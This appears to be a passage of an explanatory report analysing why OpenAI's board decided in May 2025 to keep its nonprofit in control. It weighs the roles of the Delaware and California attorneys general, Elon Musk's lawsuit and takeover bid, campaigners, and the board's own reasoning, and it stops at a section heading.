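# Why OpenAI kept nonprofit control in May 2025: the rival explanations

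## OpenAI's structure, the May 2025 announcement and the explanations on offer

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity, and the charity has controlled the business beneath it since 2019. In December 2024 the charity's board proposed giving up that control so that the business could raise money on terms familiar to investors. On 5 May 2025 the board announced that the charity would stay in control. OpenAI gave a one-sentence explanation at the time. State officials, campaigners and journalists have since explained the reversal in other ways, and several of them had a stake in the answer.

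### The charity and the company beneath it

OpenAI's founders incorporated OpenAI, Inc. in Delaware on 8 December 2015 as a nonprofit corporation. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it filed with California's registry of charities, includes the certificate of incorporation. Under that certificate the corporation is "not organized for the private gain of any person", and its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes. If it ever closes, whatever remains after its debts must go to another charity or to a government for public use. It has no shares, and under its bylaws only the directors can elect or remove directors, so no owner can overrule the board. Supervision from outside falls largely to state attorneys general. Two of them matter here, because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation that operates in California. (It took the name OpenAI Foundation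 in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.)

Much of the later dispute concerned charitable trust, a legal duty to use assets given for a charitable purpose only for that purpose. If people give money for a children's hospital, the trustees cannot use it to build an office block, however good the return. Critics of OpenAI argued that this duty covered everything the nonprofit owned, including its control of the business.

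Donations soon fell short of what OpenAI needed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI (2024) put its early cash donations at $137 million, and recalled estimating in 2019 that building AGI would take on the order of $10 billion. So in March 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that it called a "capped-profit" company. OpenAI (2019) explained that investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed multiple, and that anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for the first investors, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion.

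The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to OpenAI's charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could hold such stakes, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The nonprofit had the power to direct the business and, separately, a claim on its profits above the caps. The plans of December 2024 and May 2025 both removed the caps, but only the May plan kept the nonprofit in control.

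The board used its power in November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. He returned within days, after pressure from investors and employees. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in his newsletter, Obsolete, that investors reportedly balked at nonprofit control after that episode.

Both plans also relied on a public benefit corporation, or PBC, a form Delaware introduced in 2013, according to O'Brien and Beaty's Associated Press report *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* (2025). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people whom the company materially affects. Two of OpenAI's competitors, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, had already chosen the form. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on philanthropy and nonprofits at the University of California,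 Los Angeles, described it in Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?* as essentially permission to consider some mission besides profit. When her host asked what an aspiration like that meant, she said, "It's good PR." Lovely reported that legal scholars could find no case in which a court had held a Delaware PBC liable for neglecting its mission. With so little outside enforcement, much depends on who appoints the directors, and the two plans differed on that point.

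### The plans of December 2024 and May 2025

OpenAI published the first plan on 27 December 2024. The capped-profit company would become a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares, and the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would swap its interest for PBC shares at a value set by independent financial advisers, then hire staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI's argument was mostly financial. It wrote that investors wanted to back it but, at this scale, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The post did not plainly state that the nonprofit would lose control, but readers readily inferred it. *OpenAI considers morphing into a for-profit business that risks triggering Elon Musk* (Ghaffary, 2024) described a conventional corporation "alongside" a nonprofit arm, and ProMarket, a University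 of Chicago publication, described a nonprofit with a minority stake. Axios' *OpenAI scuttles for-profit transformation* (2025) reported that Altman had aimed to make the company independent of the nonprofit.

OpenAI (2025) set out the second plan on 5 May in a post containing a short statement by Bret Taylor, the chair of the nonprofit's board, and a letter from Altman to employees. The business would still become a PBC and ordinary stock would still replace the capped interests, but the nonprofit would now control the PBC as well as holding a large block of its shares. Taylor told reporters on a call that the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, who would probably be the nonprofit's own directors at first, but he declined to say how large its stake would be. Altman wrote that OpenAI would work out the details with the two attorneys general, Microsoft (its largest investor) and the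 members of a new commission on the nonprofit's charitable work.

The December and May plans both include the PBC, ordinary shares, the end of the profit caps and the nonprofit's charitable programme. The question is therefore why the board changed its mind about control but kept the rest of the December plan.

### OpenAI's own account

Taylor explained that the board had decided the nonprofit would keep control "after hearing from civic leaders and engaging in constructive dialogue" with the offices of the attorneys general of Delaware and California. He thanked both offices and said he looked forward to more conversations with them.

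Altman's letter is much longer and mostly about demand. He wrote that OpenAI could not supply nearly as much AI as people wanted, and that doing so would take hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps eventually trillions. His three aims were to get the resources to serve everyone, to make the nonprofit the largest and most effective in history, and to deliver beneficial AGI. He repeated Taylor's sentence on control almost word for word. He then wrote that a nonprofit had always been in charge of OpenAI and always would be, without mentioning that the December plan had pointed toward ending nonprofit control.

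In the letter, Altman explained that the profit caps had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but no longer did "in a world of many great AGI companies". He justified the PBC by noting that other AGI developers had adopted it. He gave no similar argument for keeping the nonprofit in control, saying only that the decision followed certain conversations.

OpenAI gave a fuller version ten days later, on 15 May, in a 13-page letter to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. Ann O'Leary of the law firm Jenner & Block and William Savitt of Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz wrote it on the company's behalf. *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) answered a petition against the restructuring from a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations. Lovely later obtained the letter and reported on it. The lawyers put the board's own thinking first. "After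 serious deliberation", consultation with civic leaders and engagement with both attorneys general, they wrote, the board had decided that the nonprofit would remain in control. It had done so "as part of the planned structure change it announced in December of last year".

On that account, the board had settled the details of its plan rather than reversed it. The lawyers used this to argue that the petitioners wanted Bonta to block a restructuring nobody contemplated. If control was never going to change hands, there was no sale to price and no conversion for a state to forbid. They also wrote that the courts had yet to decide whether Musk's early donations had created a charitable trust, and that in any case the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its stakes in the business, which nobody had diverted to private use. Lovely objected that the petitioners had accurately described OpenAI's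 plan as it stood in April. He was right about the timing, because a proposal under which the PBC would "run and control" the business is hard to read as one in which the nonprofit kept control.

The three accounts share some gaps. Neither Taylor nor Altman mentioned Musk, who was suing OpenAI and had recently tried to buy it. The lawyers mentioned him often, but as a hostile competitor and never as someone whose actions had influenced the board. Altman referred to investors only indirectly. The lawyers cited them as a reason to restructure but didn't say whether they had agreed to nonprofit control. None of the accounts reported that either attorney general had threatened to oppose the December plan, or described what the two offices had asked for. Taylor wrote that the decision came "after" the talks, but not how much the talks had influenced it.

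### The months before the decision

The lawyers supplied one useful date almost in passing. Writing on 15 May, they stated that the board had decided "this month", which puts the formal decision between 1 May and the announcement on 5 May. The main public events before it were these:

- **September 2024.** Altman confirmed that OpenAI was considering a change of structure, as the Associated Press reported in *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. Musk had first sued OpenAI that spring.
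- **27 December 2024.** OpenAI published the plan under which the PBC would run the business.
- **10 February 2025.** Musk and several for-profit investors offered to buy OpenAI's assets, a date that came up again in court in 2026, when Piedmont Exedra covered the trial of his lawsuit.
- **9 April 2025.** The nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations sent their petition to Bonta.
- **15 April 2025.** OpenAI announced the members of its commission on the nonprofit's charitable work.
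- **April 2025.** A separate group that included former employees and academics wrote to both attorneys general. In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* they argued that removing nonprofit control would threaten OpenAI's charitable purpose.
- **The week before 5 May 2025.** A federal judge dismissed some of Musk's claims and allowed others to go to trial in 2026.
- **5 May 2025.** OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

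Several kinds of pressure converged in those last four weeks, so timing alone will not separate them.

### The rival explanations and how to test them

Some attribute the decision to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, saying that the board gave way after their offices made it clear that they would not accept the December plan. Others credit Musk, whose lawsuit made the plan legally dangerous and whose bid suggested that the control the nonprofit was about to give up was worth a lot of money. Still others point to organised opposition from nonprofits, former employees and academics, who could not veto the plan but could press the officials who might.

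Investors had no evident wish for nonprofit control, but their willingness to tolerate it may have made OpenAI's retreat feasible. Lovely came close to this view when he wrote that the revised plan looked designed to placate both critics and investors by keeping the appearance of control while changing its substance. The last possibility is that the board changed its mind on the merits.

These can be true together. A petition may stiffen an attorney general, and a board may retreat from a legal threat sooner once it knows that the money will stay. To sort out how much each one contributed, the same four questions apply to all of them:

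1. Could this pressure have stopped the plan?
2. Did it grow before the decision?
3. Does what OpenAI conceded match what those applying the pressure demanded?
4. Who says it mattered, and what interest do they have in saying so?

The first question separates the power to block a restructuring from the power to embarrass the people proposing it. The second, whether the pressure grew, matters because some of it already existed when OpenAI wrote the December plan. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), issued that October, Bonta said his investigation had begun a year and a half earlier, in about the spring of 2024. Since the investigation did not deter the board in December, it can explain the May decision only if something about it changed in between. The third question is how closely the concession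 matched the demand. The board agreed to keep nonprofit control but did not drop its plan to end the profit caps, so an explanation based on pressure from people who wanted to keep both must also account for why the caps were not kept.

Interest matters here because almost none of the sources is disinterested. Bonta said that his office had "secured concessions". In a statement carried by Delaware News (2025), his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, spoke of "a long and intensive negotiation". Both hold elected office and gain from a visible result. Bracy (2026) credited campaigners with the state's involvement in her headline, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. ProMarket attributed the retreat to backlash, and disclosed in the same article that its faculty director, Luigi Zingales, had signed the open letter. OpenAI, by contrast, had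 an interest in presenting the decision as the result of dialogue and careful thought. These interests don't make the accounts false, but an admission against the speaker's own interest should count for more than a claim of credit.

### Did the board change its mind on the merits?

The board could have stopped the plan, since the plan was its own. The December post described the directors as still "evaluating" the structure, and the lawyers wrote that they had spent a year considering whether and how to reorganise. The letter listed eight independent directors, among them Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor who works on AI safety. Such directors might well have concluded that control was worth keeping. The lawyers argued that if the nonprofit directed the PBC, money for charitable work would be "prioritized, sustained, and commensurate"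 with the company's revenues and profits. O'Brien and Beaty quoted Altman telling reporters that, given OpenAI's mission, "we don't want to be a fully normal company".

But these considerations were all available in December, when OpenAI said that shares alone would make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced in history. The main argument for loosening the structure, competition for capital, had not weakened since. The lawyers said the pressures behind the 2019 restructuring had "only intensified". If the board reconsidered the merits in the spring of 2025, the reasons on record should have strengthened its support for its December position.

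The sources for this explanation are also weak, since they were lawyers writing for OpenAI to an official whose opposition could have stopped the restructuring. Some people doubt that the board was independent enough to reach such a view alone. A former employee told Obsolete that a supermajority of the directors were Altman loyalists who could not act as a check on him. If so, it is odd that they dropped something he had wanted without being pushed. But the former employee is anonymous and clearly angry, so the remark deserves only modest weight.

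The explanation is also trivially true in one sense. Directors who abandon a plan because they expect to lose in court are still exercising judgment. To rival the other explanations, this one has to mean that the board would have kept nonprofit control even if nobody outside had objected. Nothing in OpenAI's three accounts supports that, and all of them place conversations with outsiders before the decision. Better evidence would have to come from board minutes or testimony showing that a director argued for nonprofit control before the attorneys general or the petitioners did.

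## The attorneys general of Delaware and California

Taylor, Altman and the company's lawyers all said that talks with the attorneys general's offices in Delaware and California came before the board's decision. A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer, and the job includes supervising charities. Neither Jennings in Delaware nor Bonta in California could simply veto OpenAI's plan, but they could take the nonprofit's directors to court. OpenAI had reason to avoid that while it was trying to raise tens of billions of dollars.

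### Whom the office represents

If directors of an ordinary company sell its best asset too cheaply, the shareholders can sue. A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are usually too large and vague a group to sue for themselves, so the law gives that job mainly to the attorney general. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofit corporations, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

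An attorney general could make two different complaints about the December plan: that the nonprofit might get too little for what it gave up, or that the plan would divert its assets from their charitable purpose. The second kind of complaint arose in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), in which some trustees of a college of osteopathy sued to stop their colleagues from turning it into a conventional medical school. California's supreme court let the suit proceed without requiring the trustees to show that the college was losing money, since their complaint was that its assets existed to teach osteopathy.

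OpenAI's nonprofit exists to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and controlling a company trying to build AGI was its most direct way to do that. Shares in that company, however valuable, would have paid for work in health care and education without giving the nonprofit much say over AGI. Taylor's response in October 2024 was mainly about price. He said in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) that any restructuring would ensure that the nonprofit "receives full value for its current stake". Rob Wiblin, a host of the podcast 80,000 Hours, objected to the change of purpose in *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?* (2025), an interview with Rose Chan Loui recorded the day after the reversal. He called it "just crazy" that OpenAI had proposed to take the existing money and "pursue a completely different purpose".

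Jennings and Bonta also had an institutional stake in the December plan they were reviewing. Their authority over charities reached OpenAI's business only because a charity controlled it. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from the campaign behind the April open letter, Not For Private Gain, said the plan "would have eliminated nearly all Attorney General oversight of the PBC's operations". It argued that if the PBC had then ignored its mission, only its shareholders could have gone to court.

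### From a letter to a lawsuit

An attorney general's office usually starts by asking for information. California's Government Code lets the attorney general order people to testify under oath and produce a charity's records, in order to check that the charity is following its stated purposes. Delaware's Department of Justice can also compel evidence. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that the department served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. If the answers trouble the office, it can tell the charity what it objects to and negotiate, then sue if negotiation fails.

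Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code names the attorney general among the few parties who may sue over a breach of charitable trust. A court can block the transaction or order a remedy for a breach that has already happened. Section 5223 allows a court to remove a charity's directors. OpenAI (2026) cited that section in a filing against Musk, arguing that he could not seek removal because only a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general could. Bonta, as attorney general, therefore could. The filing cited two cases in which California had used the section, both involving veterans' charities. Nothing public suggests that Bonta's office considered using it to remove OpenAI's directors.

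Delaware's corporation law lets the attorney general ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers. That remedy is drastic, and a suit accusing the directors of betraying the charity's purpose would have been far more likely.

According to OpenAI, neither state had a law requiring it to get approval in advance. California has such a law, section 5914, for nonprofits that run hospitals and other health facilities, and the petitioners cited the state's actions in the 1990s when nonprofit health providers became for-profit companies. OpenAI's lawyers replied in their letter of 15 May that those actions depended on a statute that didn't apply to OpenAI. If they were right, it was up to the states to go to court. Jennings's spokesman, Mat Marshall, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning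 into a typical for-profit company* that Delaware rarely intervened at the level of a corporate charter, and that when it did, the case usually involved a nonprofit hospital.

A suit might also have failed. OpenAI could have argued that giving up control was the best way to pay for its mission, and that the choice belonged to the directors. Axios reported in October 2024 that legal experts thought the company could find a way to convert, and that Delaware had a reputation for leaving both companies and charities alone. OpenAI therefore had reason in December to think that Jennings might not use her power to sue.

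### Delaware's claim and California's

Delaware had authority because OpenAI, Inc. was incorporated there. American courts generally follow the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state where a corporation was formed governs its directors' duties. So Jennings could clearly ask whether OpenAI's directors were keeping to the purpose in its certificate of incorporation.

Bonta's claim rested on where OpenAI had its offices and its assets. San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* argued that California could protect the assets of an out-of-state charity that had built them up in California, did most of its work there and had little contact with its state of incorporation. The petitioners cited *Lidow v. Superior Court*, a 2012 case in which a California court declined to apply Delaware law. That case concerned the ousted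 chief executive of an ordinary company, so it supported their argument only by analogy.

California's charity-supervision statute gave them a stronger legal basis, because it covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold property in the state for charitable purposes. OpenAI had also acted for years like a charity under California's supervision. It registered with the state in 2017, and its lawyers reminded Bonta that it had reported the 2019 restructuring to his office.

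OpenAI's lawyers had a possible jurisdictional defence against California but chose not to argue it while the talks continued. A footnote to their letter mentions disputes over the scope of Bonta's authority and over whether California or Delaware law applied. They wrote that such questions were "not profitably addressed" while OpenAI was cooperating with both offices. Winning the argument would have been of limited use anyway, because Delaware's claim did not depend on it and the two offices were coordinating their reviews.

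### Why a non-objection was worth having

In October 2025, after a year of negotiation, Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection, and Bonta agreed to similar terms. An official's promise not to object mattered a good deal to a company selling shares, because buyers want to know that the nonprofit had the right to give up what it gave up. If an attorney general later convinced a court that the exchange had breached a charitable trust, the judge might order the parties to undo it.

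Musk asked for that remedy in April 2026, after the recapitalization had closed. OpenAI responded that both attorneys general had approved the deal, and that Musk had once treated their approval as the missing condition. The attorneys general did not represent Musk, but their approval helped OpenAI oppose his request.

Delay was also a threat to OpenAI. According to Axios, it had promised investors that it would convert within two years or return their money, and in May 2025 its lawyers told Bonta that the investments it had secured were "conditioned on near-term structure changes". A lawsuit by either state could have used up much of that time even if OpenAI eventually won. The Financial Times' *OpenAI pressed on safety after deaths of ChatGPT users* reported in September 2025 that Bonta and Jennings would "ultimately determine" whether investors could take traditional equity and OpenAI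 could go public. That overstates their powers under the statutes, but it seems about right as a description of OpenAI's commercial position.

### What the two offices did before May 2025

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news reports that OpenAI planned to convert. That month she wrote to OpenAI's lawyers asking to see the terms of any deal before it closed. She argued that OpenAI's beneficiaries stood to lose if charitable property passed into private hands "without due consideration". OpenAI told Axios it looked forward to continuing the discussion.

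Bonta later said his investigation began in about the spring of 2024. The earliest step on the public record was a 6 December letter to OpenAI from Christopher Lamerdin, a deputy attorney general. According to CalMatters (2025), Lamerdin quoted the language in the nonprofit's articles that made its assets "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purpose, and cited his office's duty to protect assets held in charitable trust. He asked how OpenAI intended to move assets out of the nonprofit, what they were worth and what the restructuring would involve, and requested a reply by 8 January. When asked whether OpenAI had replied, the office declined to comment on an ongoing investigation, according to Local News Matters.

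Both letters went out before OpenAI published the December plan, so the board knew that the two attorneys general were asking questions when it went ahead. The letters dealt with assets, and in the passages that Axios and CalMatters quoted, neither official told OpenAI that the nonprofit had to keep control. If either said so before May, it was probably in the private talks that followed the letters.

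Musk's federal lawsuit gave both offices a more public venue. In an amicus brief, a submission from someone who is not a party to the case, Jennings disclosed that she was investigating the planned change, according to *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (Law360, 2025). Musk welcomed the investigation but complained that it had come too late and that Delaware had already failed as a regulator, according to *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (Mealey's, 2025).

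Bonta was in the case only because Musk had named him as a defendant. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a pseudonymous post based on the filings, reports that his office asked the judge to dismiss him and seems to have taken no position on the merits. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Jennings and Bonta had both "filed court papers challenging the proposed business structure". That overstates what they did before May, since Jennings told the judge about an investigation and Bonta asked to leave the case. The newspaper also reported that lawyers for the two states had argued that OpenAI's public mission must survive the restructuring. They may well have, but the article gives no date, so they could have made the argument after May.

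The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, gave OpenAI a better reason to worry in March 2025. She refused Musk's request to halt the conversion, but she called his chance of proving a charitable trust a "toss-up" and offered an early trial. Lovely concluded that the two attorneys general were better placed than Musk because they "unquestionably have standing", meaning the right to bring the case. The pseudonymous author thought Lovely had misread the order. The judge had found Musk's standing sufficient for the time being. She was unsure whether his emails and donations had created a trust, and her remarks about the public interest applied only if they had.

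That is the better reading of the order, but it weakens Musk's case more than it would weaken a state's. Jennings or Bonta could have started from the certificate of incorporation, as Lamerdin had done in December, without relying on Musk's emails. By the end of March the board had seen a federal judge take the charitable trust claim seriously, and two officials with a stronger version of that claim were still deciding what to do. The order is one of the few public events between December and May that plausibly made a state lawsuit look more dangerous.

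In April, Bonta's office received the petition against the restructuring and refused to let Musk sue in California's name. Neither event shows what the office was telling OpenAI.

Delaware had barely begun the financial part of its review when OpenAI's board changed course on 5 May. Jennings eventually retained the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and the investment bank Moelis & Company to support Owen Lefkon, the state's director of fraud and consumer protection. But Bloomberg Law's *Delaware AG Seeking Bank to Advise on OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported on 29 May that she was still planning to hire a bank, so a valuation by Moelis cannot have persuaded the board. If Jennings pressed OpenAI before 5 May, she probably used legal arguments, which are more likely to have concerned the nonprofit's purpose than the price of its stake.

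The board may also have dropped its plan to end nonprofit control partly to avoid an argument about how much that control was worth, before either state had hired anyone to value it. Keeping control made the question of price easier for OpenAI as well. On 15 May its lawyers told Bonta that he did not need a valuation "premised on a change of control that will not occur".

### What the officials later said

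Jennings claimed no credit at first. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) quotes a statement she gave Wired after the announcement, in which she said that "now that the company has a new plan" she would review it to ensure that the nonprofit "retains appropriate control". Her calling it a new plan is hard to reconcile with the lawyers' claim, ten days after the announcement, that the board had merely filled in the details of the old one.

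By 28 October Jennings was more direct. Her department stated that OpenAI had first proposed to remove the nonprofit from overseeing the business, and that it changed course "after engagement and prompting by Jennings and her colleague, California AG Rob Bonta". No official has given a clearer account of the cause, but "prompting" could mean anything from a warning that Delaware would sue to a question in a meeting about whether the board had considered keeping control.

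The same statement lists three concerns that Jennings said she had held since her review began:

- The nonprofit's public safety mission should come before the PBC's financial interests.
- The nonprofit should keep control of the PBC.
- The nonprofit should get fair treatment, both in money and in access to OpenAI's technology.

This list would explain why the May plan restored control but still ended the profit caps, which is otherwise puzzling. Her three concerns included control but not the caps. A large enough block of shares could in principle compensate the nonprofit for what it would lose when the caps ended. An official with these priorities might have insisted on control and bargained over the rest.

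The list has a weakness as evidence, though, because Jennings published it a year after she began, when she already knew what OpenAI had conceded. The passages Axios quoted from her October 2024 letter concern the charity's assets, which come closest to the third item on the list, and do not mention control. A document from the winter of 2024–25 that mentioned control would be more convincing.

Bonta was more cautious than Jennings. The California Attorney General's Office quoted him describing an investigation into "OpenAI's initial plan to restructure, followed by its revised plan to recapitalize", which he said had included extensive negotiations and produced concessions. Jennings claimed, on behalf of them both, that their questions about the first plan had led to the second, but Bonta did not say this. He also did not say that OpenAI had made any of the concessions before May.

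Both attorneys general had reasons to emphasise what the talks had achieved. They had decided not to sue, and Musk had been accusing Delaware of neglect since January. The day after their announcements, his lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the two officials could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

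OpenAI broadly agreed with Jennings's account. Taylor acknowledged in October that the company had changed its plan in discussion with both states, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. His agreement is some evidence for the account, but OpenAI had its own reasons to prefer this explanation. The attorneys general would continue to supervise the nonprofit, so it made sense to stay on good terms with them. Deferring to public officials also looked better than yielding to a competitor. On the May press call, Altman apparently said that Musk's lawsuit had nothing to do with the change, a denial that Fortune (2025) openly disbelieved.

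### Did they reject the December plan?

Some outside lawyers and commentators go further than either official. 80,000 Hours wrote in its summary of *OpenAI*, its November 2025 interview with the litigator Tyler Whitmer, that the attorneys general "rejected" the original proposal and forced a new structure. Whitmer founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and had campaigned against the plan. He knew the law and the published documents well, but he was not speaking for either office.

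The word "rejected" also blurs the distinction between the decision in May and the terms agreed in October. In a statement they signed in October for Not For Private Gain, Whitmer and his colleagues wrote more precisely that the attorneys general had "extracted 20 concessions" before agreeing not to object. Signed documents support that description of the October bargaining, but no comparable document from the months before May, such as a letter of refusal, draft complaint or list of demands, is known to be public. The introduction to Chan Loui's interview describes "a far more consequential confrontation behind closed doors", but only as "likely".

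A milder version is easier to believe. The two offices may have raised enough objections for OpenAI's lawyers to advise the board that a non-objection would come slowly, or never, unless the nonprofit kept control. On 15 May the lawyers wrote that they had discussed OpenAI's legal obligations "in detail" with Bonta's office, so the talks were substantive by then. In this version the attorneys general are still a cause of the reversal, even if they never delivered an ultimatum.

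Later interviews have added little about those talks. In October 2025 Jennings warned in the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom" in future. One of her lawyers, speaking about the final settlement, told the paper that OpenAI's charter was "one of the key concessions that we got". Not For Private Gain quoted both remarks.

The 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit could have revealed more, but Musk had little interest in a detailed account of what the states had won. His lawyer told the judge beforehand that he would mention the October 2025 recapitalization without going into much detail, and Musk asked her to exclude documents about the states' review. Taylor testified that both states had approved the restructuring and that the nonprofit's board still controlled the business, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership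 with OpenAI*. The article contains nothing about how the parties reached that outcome.

In an April 2026 trial filing, OpenAI opposed Musk's request to unwind the deal. The company told the judge that the final transaction was "substantially different" from the early version Musk had tried to block. It said the transaction had followed "substantial negotiations with both Attorneys General" and that the changes included provisions "confirming that the nonprofit remained in control". William Savitt, whose name is on the filing, had also signed the May 2025 letter telling Bonta that nonprofit control was part of the structure change announced the previous December.

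Both accounts suited OpenAI when it gave them. In 2025 it wanted to persuade Bonta that the petitioners were attacking a plan that did not exist. In 2026 it wanted to persuade a judge that the states had already supervised and improved the deal, which left less for Musk to put right. The later account fits the text of the December plan much better, and it supports Jennings's claim that the two offices influenced the structure. But the negotiation OpenAI described ran until October, so the filing does not establish whether Jennings and Bonta asked for nonprofit control before 5 May or only secured written guarantees of it after the board had announced its decision.

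## Elon Musk's lawsuit and takeover bid

Musk had no official say in OpenAI's restructuring, but his lawsuit meant that a court might block the December plan or undo it afterwards. In February 2025 he also offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which could have raised the price of ending nonprofit control. Either the lawsuit or the bid could have pushed the board toward its May decision. But the bid also damaged the lawsuit, because it made Musk look more like a competitor trying to buy a charity than a donor protecting it.

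### The charitable-trust claim

Musk first sued Altman and OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 29 February 2024. He dropped that case in June and filed a larger one in federal court on 5 August. After he expanded it in November to include Microsoft, it contained 26 claims, including antitrust and racketeering claims. The claim of breach of charitable trust bore most directly on the December plan. Musk said he had donated on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a charity serving the public, and that OpenAI had accepted his money on those terms.

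Musk had to show that his gifts were made and accepted for a specific purpose, because donors don't usually keep control over what they give. If someone gives a university $1 million because she admires its classics department, the university can still spend the money on chemistry. But if she gave it for classics, and the university accepted it for that purpose, the university may hold it in trust for classics, and a court can stop it from buying laboratory equipment with the money.

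Musk had no gift agreement, so he relied mainly on emails. *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) reproduces the important ones. In September 2017, when the founders were arguing about a for-profit structure, Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others had made "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Altman answered, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" OpenAI argued that no such exchange put conditions on the donations. It also produced evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company.

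Meyer (2025), in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*, quoted a sceptic, Geeta Kohli Tewari, who teaches business law at Delaware Law School. She said a donor without a binding contract could not control a nonprofit's decision to convert. In her view, the case depended on whether Altman's reassurance had bound OpenAI or was only an "illusory promise".

The existence of a trust also affected whether Musk could sue. He had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and had no current role there. Older legal authority generally left the enforcement of charitable trusts to attorneys general, but newer authority also allows a suit by the settlor, the person whose gift created the trust. Gonzalez Rogers followed the newer approach when she ruled on Musk's request for an injunction, and let him continue.

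### The order of 4 March 2025

Musk had asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped OpenAI from converting until the case was over. Courts rarely grant these orders because the losing side has to obey before a trial. A judge considers whether the person asking is likely to win, whether he would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, which side the order would hurt more, and what the public interest requires.

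Gonzalez Rogers rejected all four of Musk's requests, and three were weak. She found no admissible evidence that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to starve competitors of investment. The people Musk accused of having conflicting ties to both companies had left their OpenAI posts before he complained, and he had no right to bring a claim of self-dealing. On the fourth request, to stop the conversion, she found the evidence for a charitable trust a "toss-up," which was not enough for an injunction.

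Her other findings on the conversion were much better for Musk, although they all depended on there being a trust. If there was one, she wrote, preventing a breach would serve the public interest, and the balance of fairness would "certainly tip" toward him. She saw nothing unfair in making OpenAI keep its corporate form for a while if the case moved quickly. She also agreed that "significant and irreparable harm" occurs when a nonprofit uses the public's money to become a for-profit. She counted donors' tax deductions as part of that money.

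The judge thought the full case would not be ready for trial until 2027 or 2028. Because of the public interest, she offered to hear the trust claim, and perhaps the related contract claims, in autumn 2025 if the parties put the rest of the case on hold.

Joseph Grundfest, an emeritus professor at Stanford Law School, considered this a win for Musk. He said in Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* that the judge saw "potential merit in Musk's claim, but needs more evidence". The article itself argued that Musk had gained the right to obtain OpenAI's internal documents and question its leaders under oath, and that investors would now worry about how a later judgment might affect their rights. It also noted that OpenAI had been trying to discredit Musk as a jealous competitor. Gonzalez Rogers had treated his motives as separate from whether OpenAI was keeping to its charitable purpose.

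Michael Dorff, who heads a business law institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the order "a big win", in remarks Meyer took from Lovely's reporting. He thought a pending trial would seriously hinder the conversion, partly because directors could be personally liable if they went ahead and a court later found the conversion illegal. If he was right, the order gave each director a personal reason to be cautious.

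Both men inferred a lot from a motion that Musk had lost. The judge had not found that a trust existed, and her order left OpenAI free to continue with its plan. But she had refused to dismiss the claim, so the board could no longer assume that the claim would end before trial.

The timetable affected how dangerous the lawsuit was to OpenAI. Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that the company had to complete its transition by the end of 2025 to secure a $40 billion funding round. A trial in the autumn could have ended in defeat only weeks before that deadline. But by mid-April, the parties were expecting a jury trial in the spring of 2026. OpenAI could therefore complete the transition before the trial, but it would then have to defend the change in court, and a judge might order the company to undo it.

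OpenAI accepted that risk under the May plan and completed the recapitalization in October 2025, before Musk's trial. The pending trial was evidently not enough by itself to stop OpenAI or its investors. But by then the nonprofit was keeping control and both attorneys general had agreed not to object, which made the May plan easier to defend than the December plan would have been.

### The state turns Musk down

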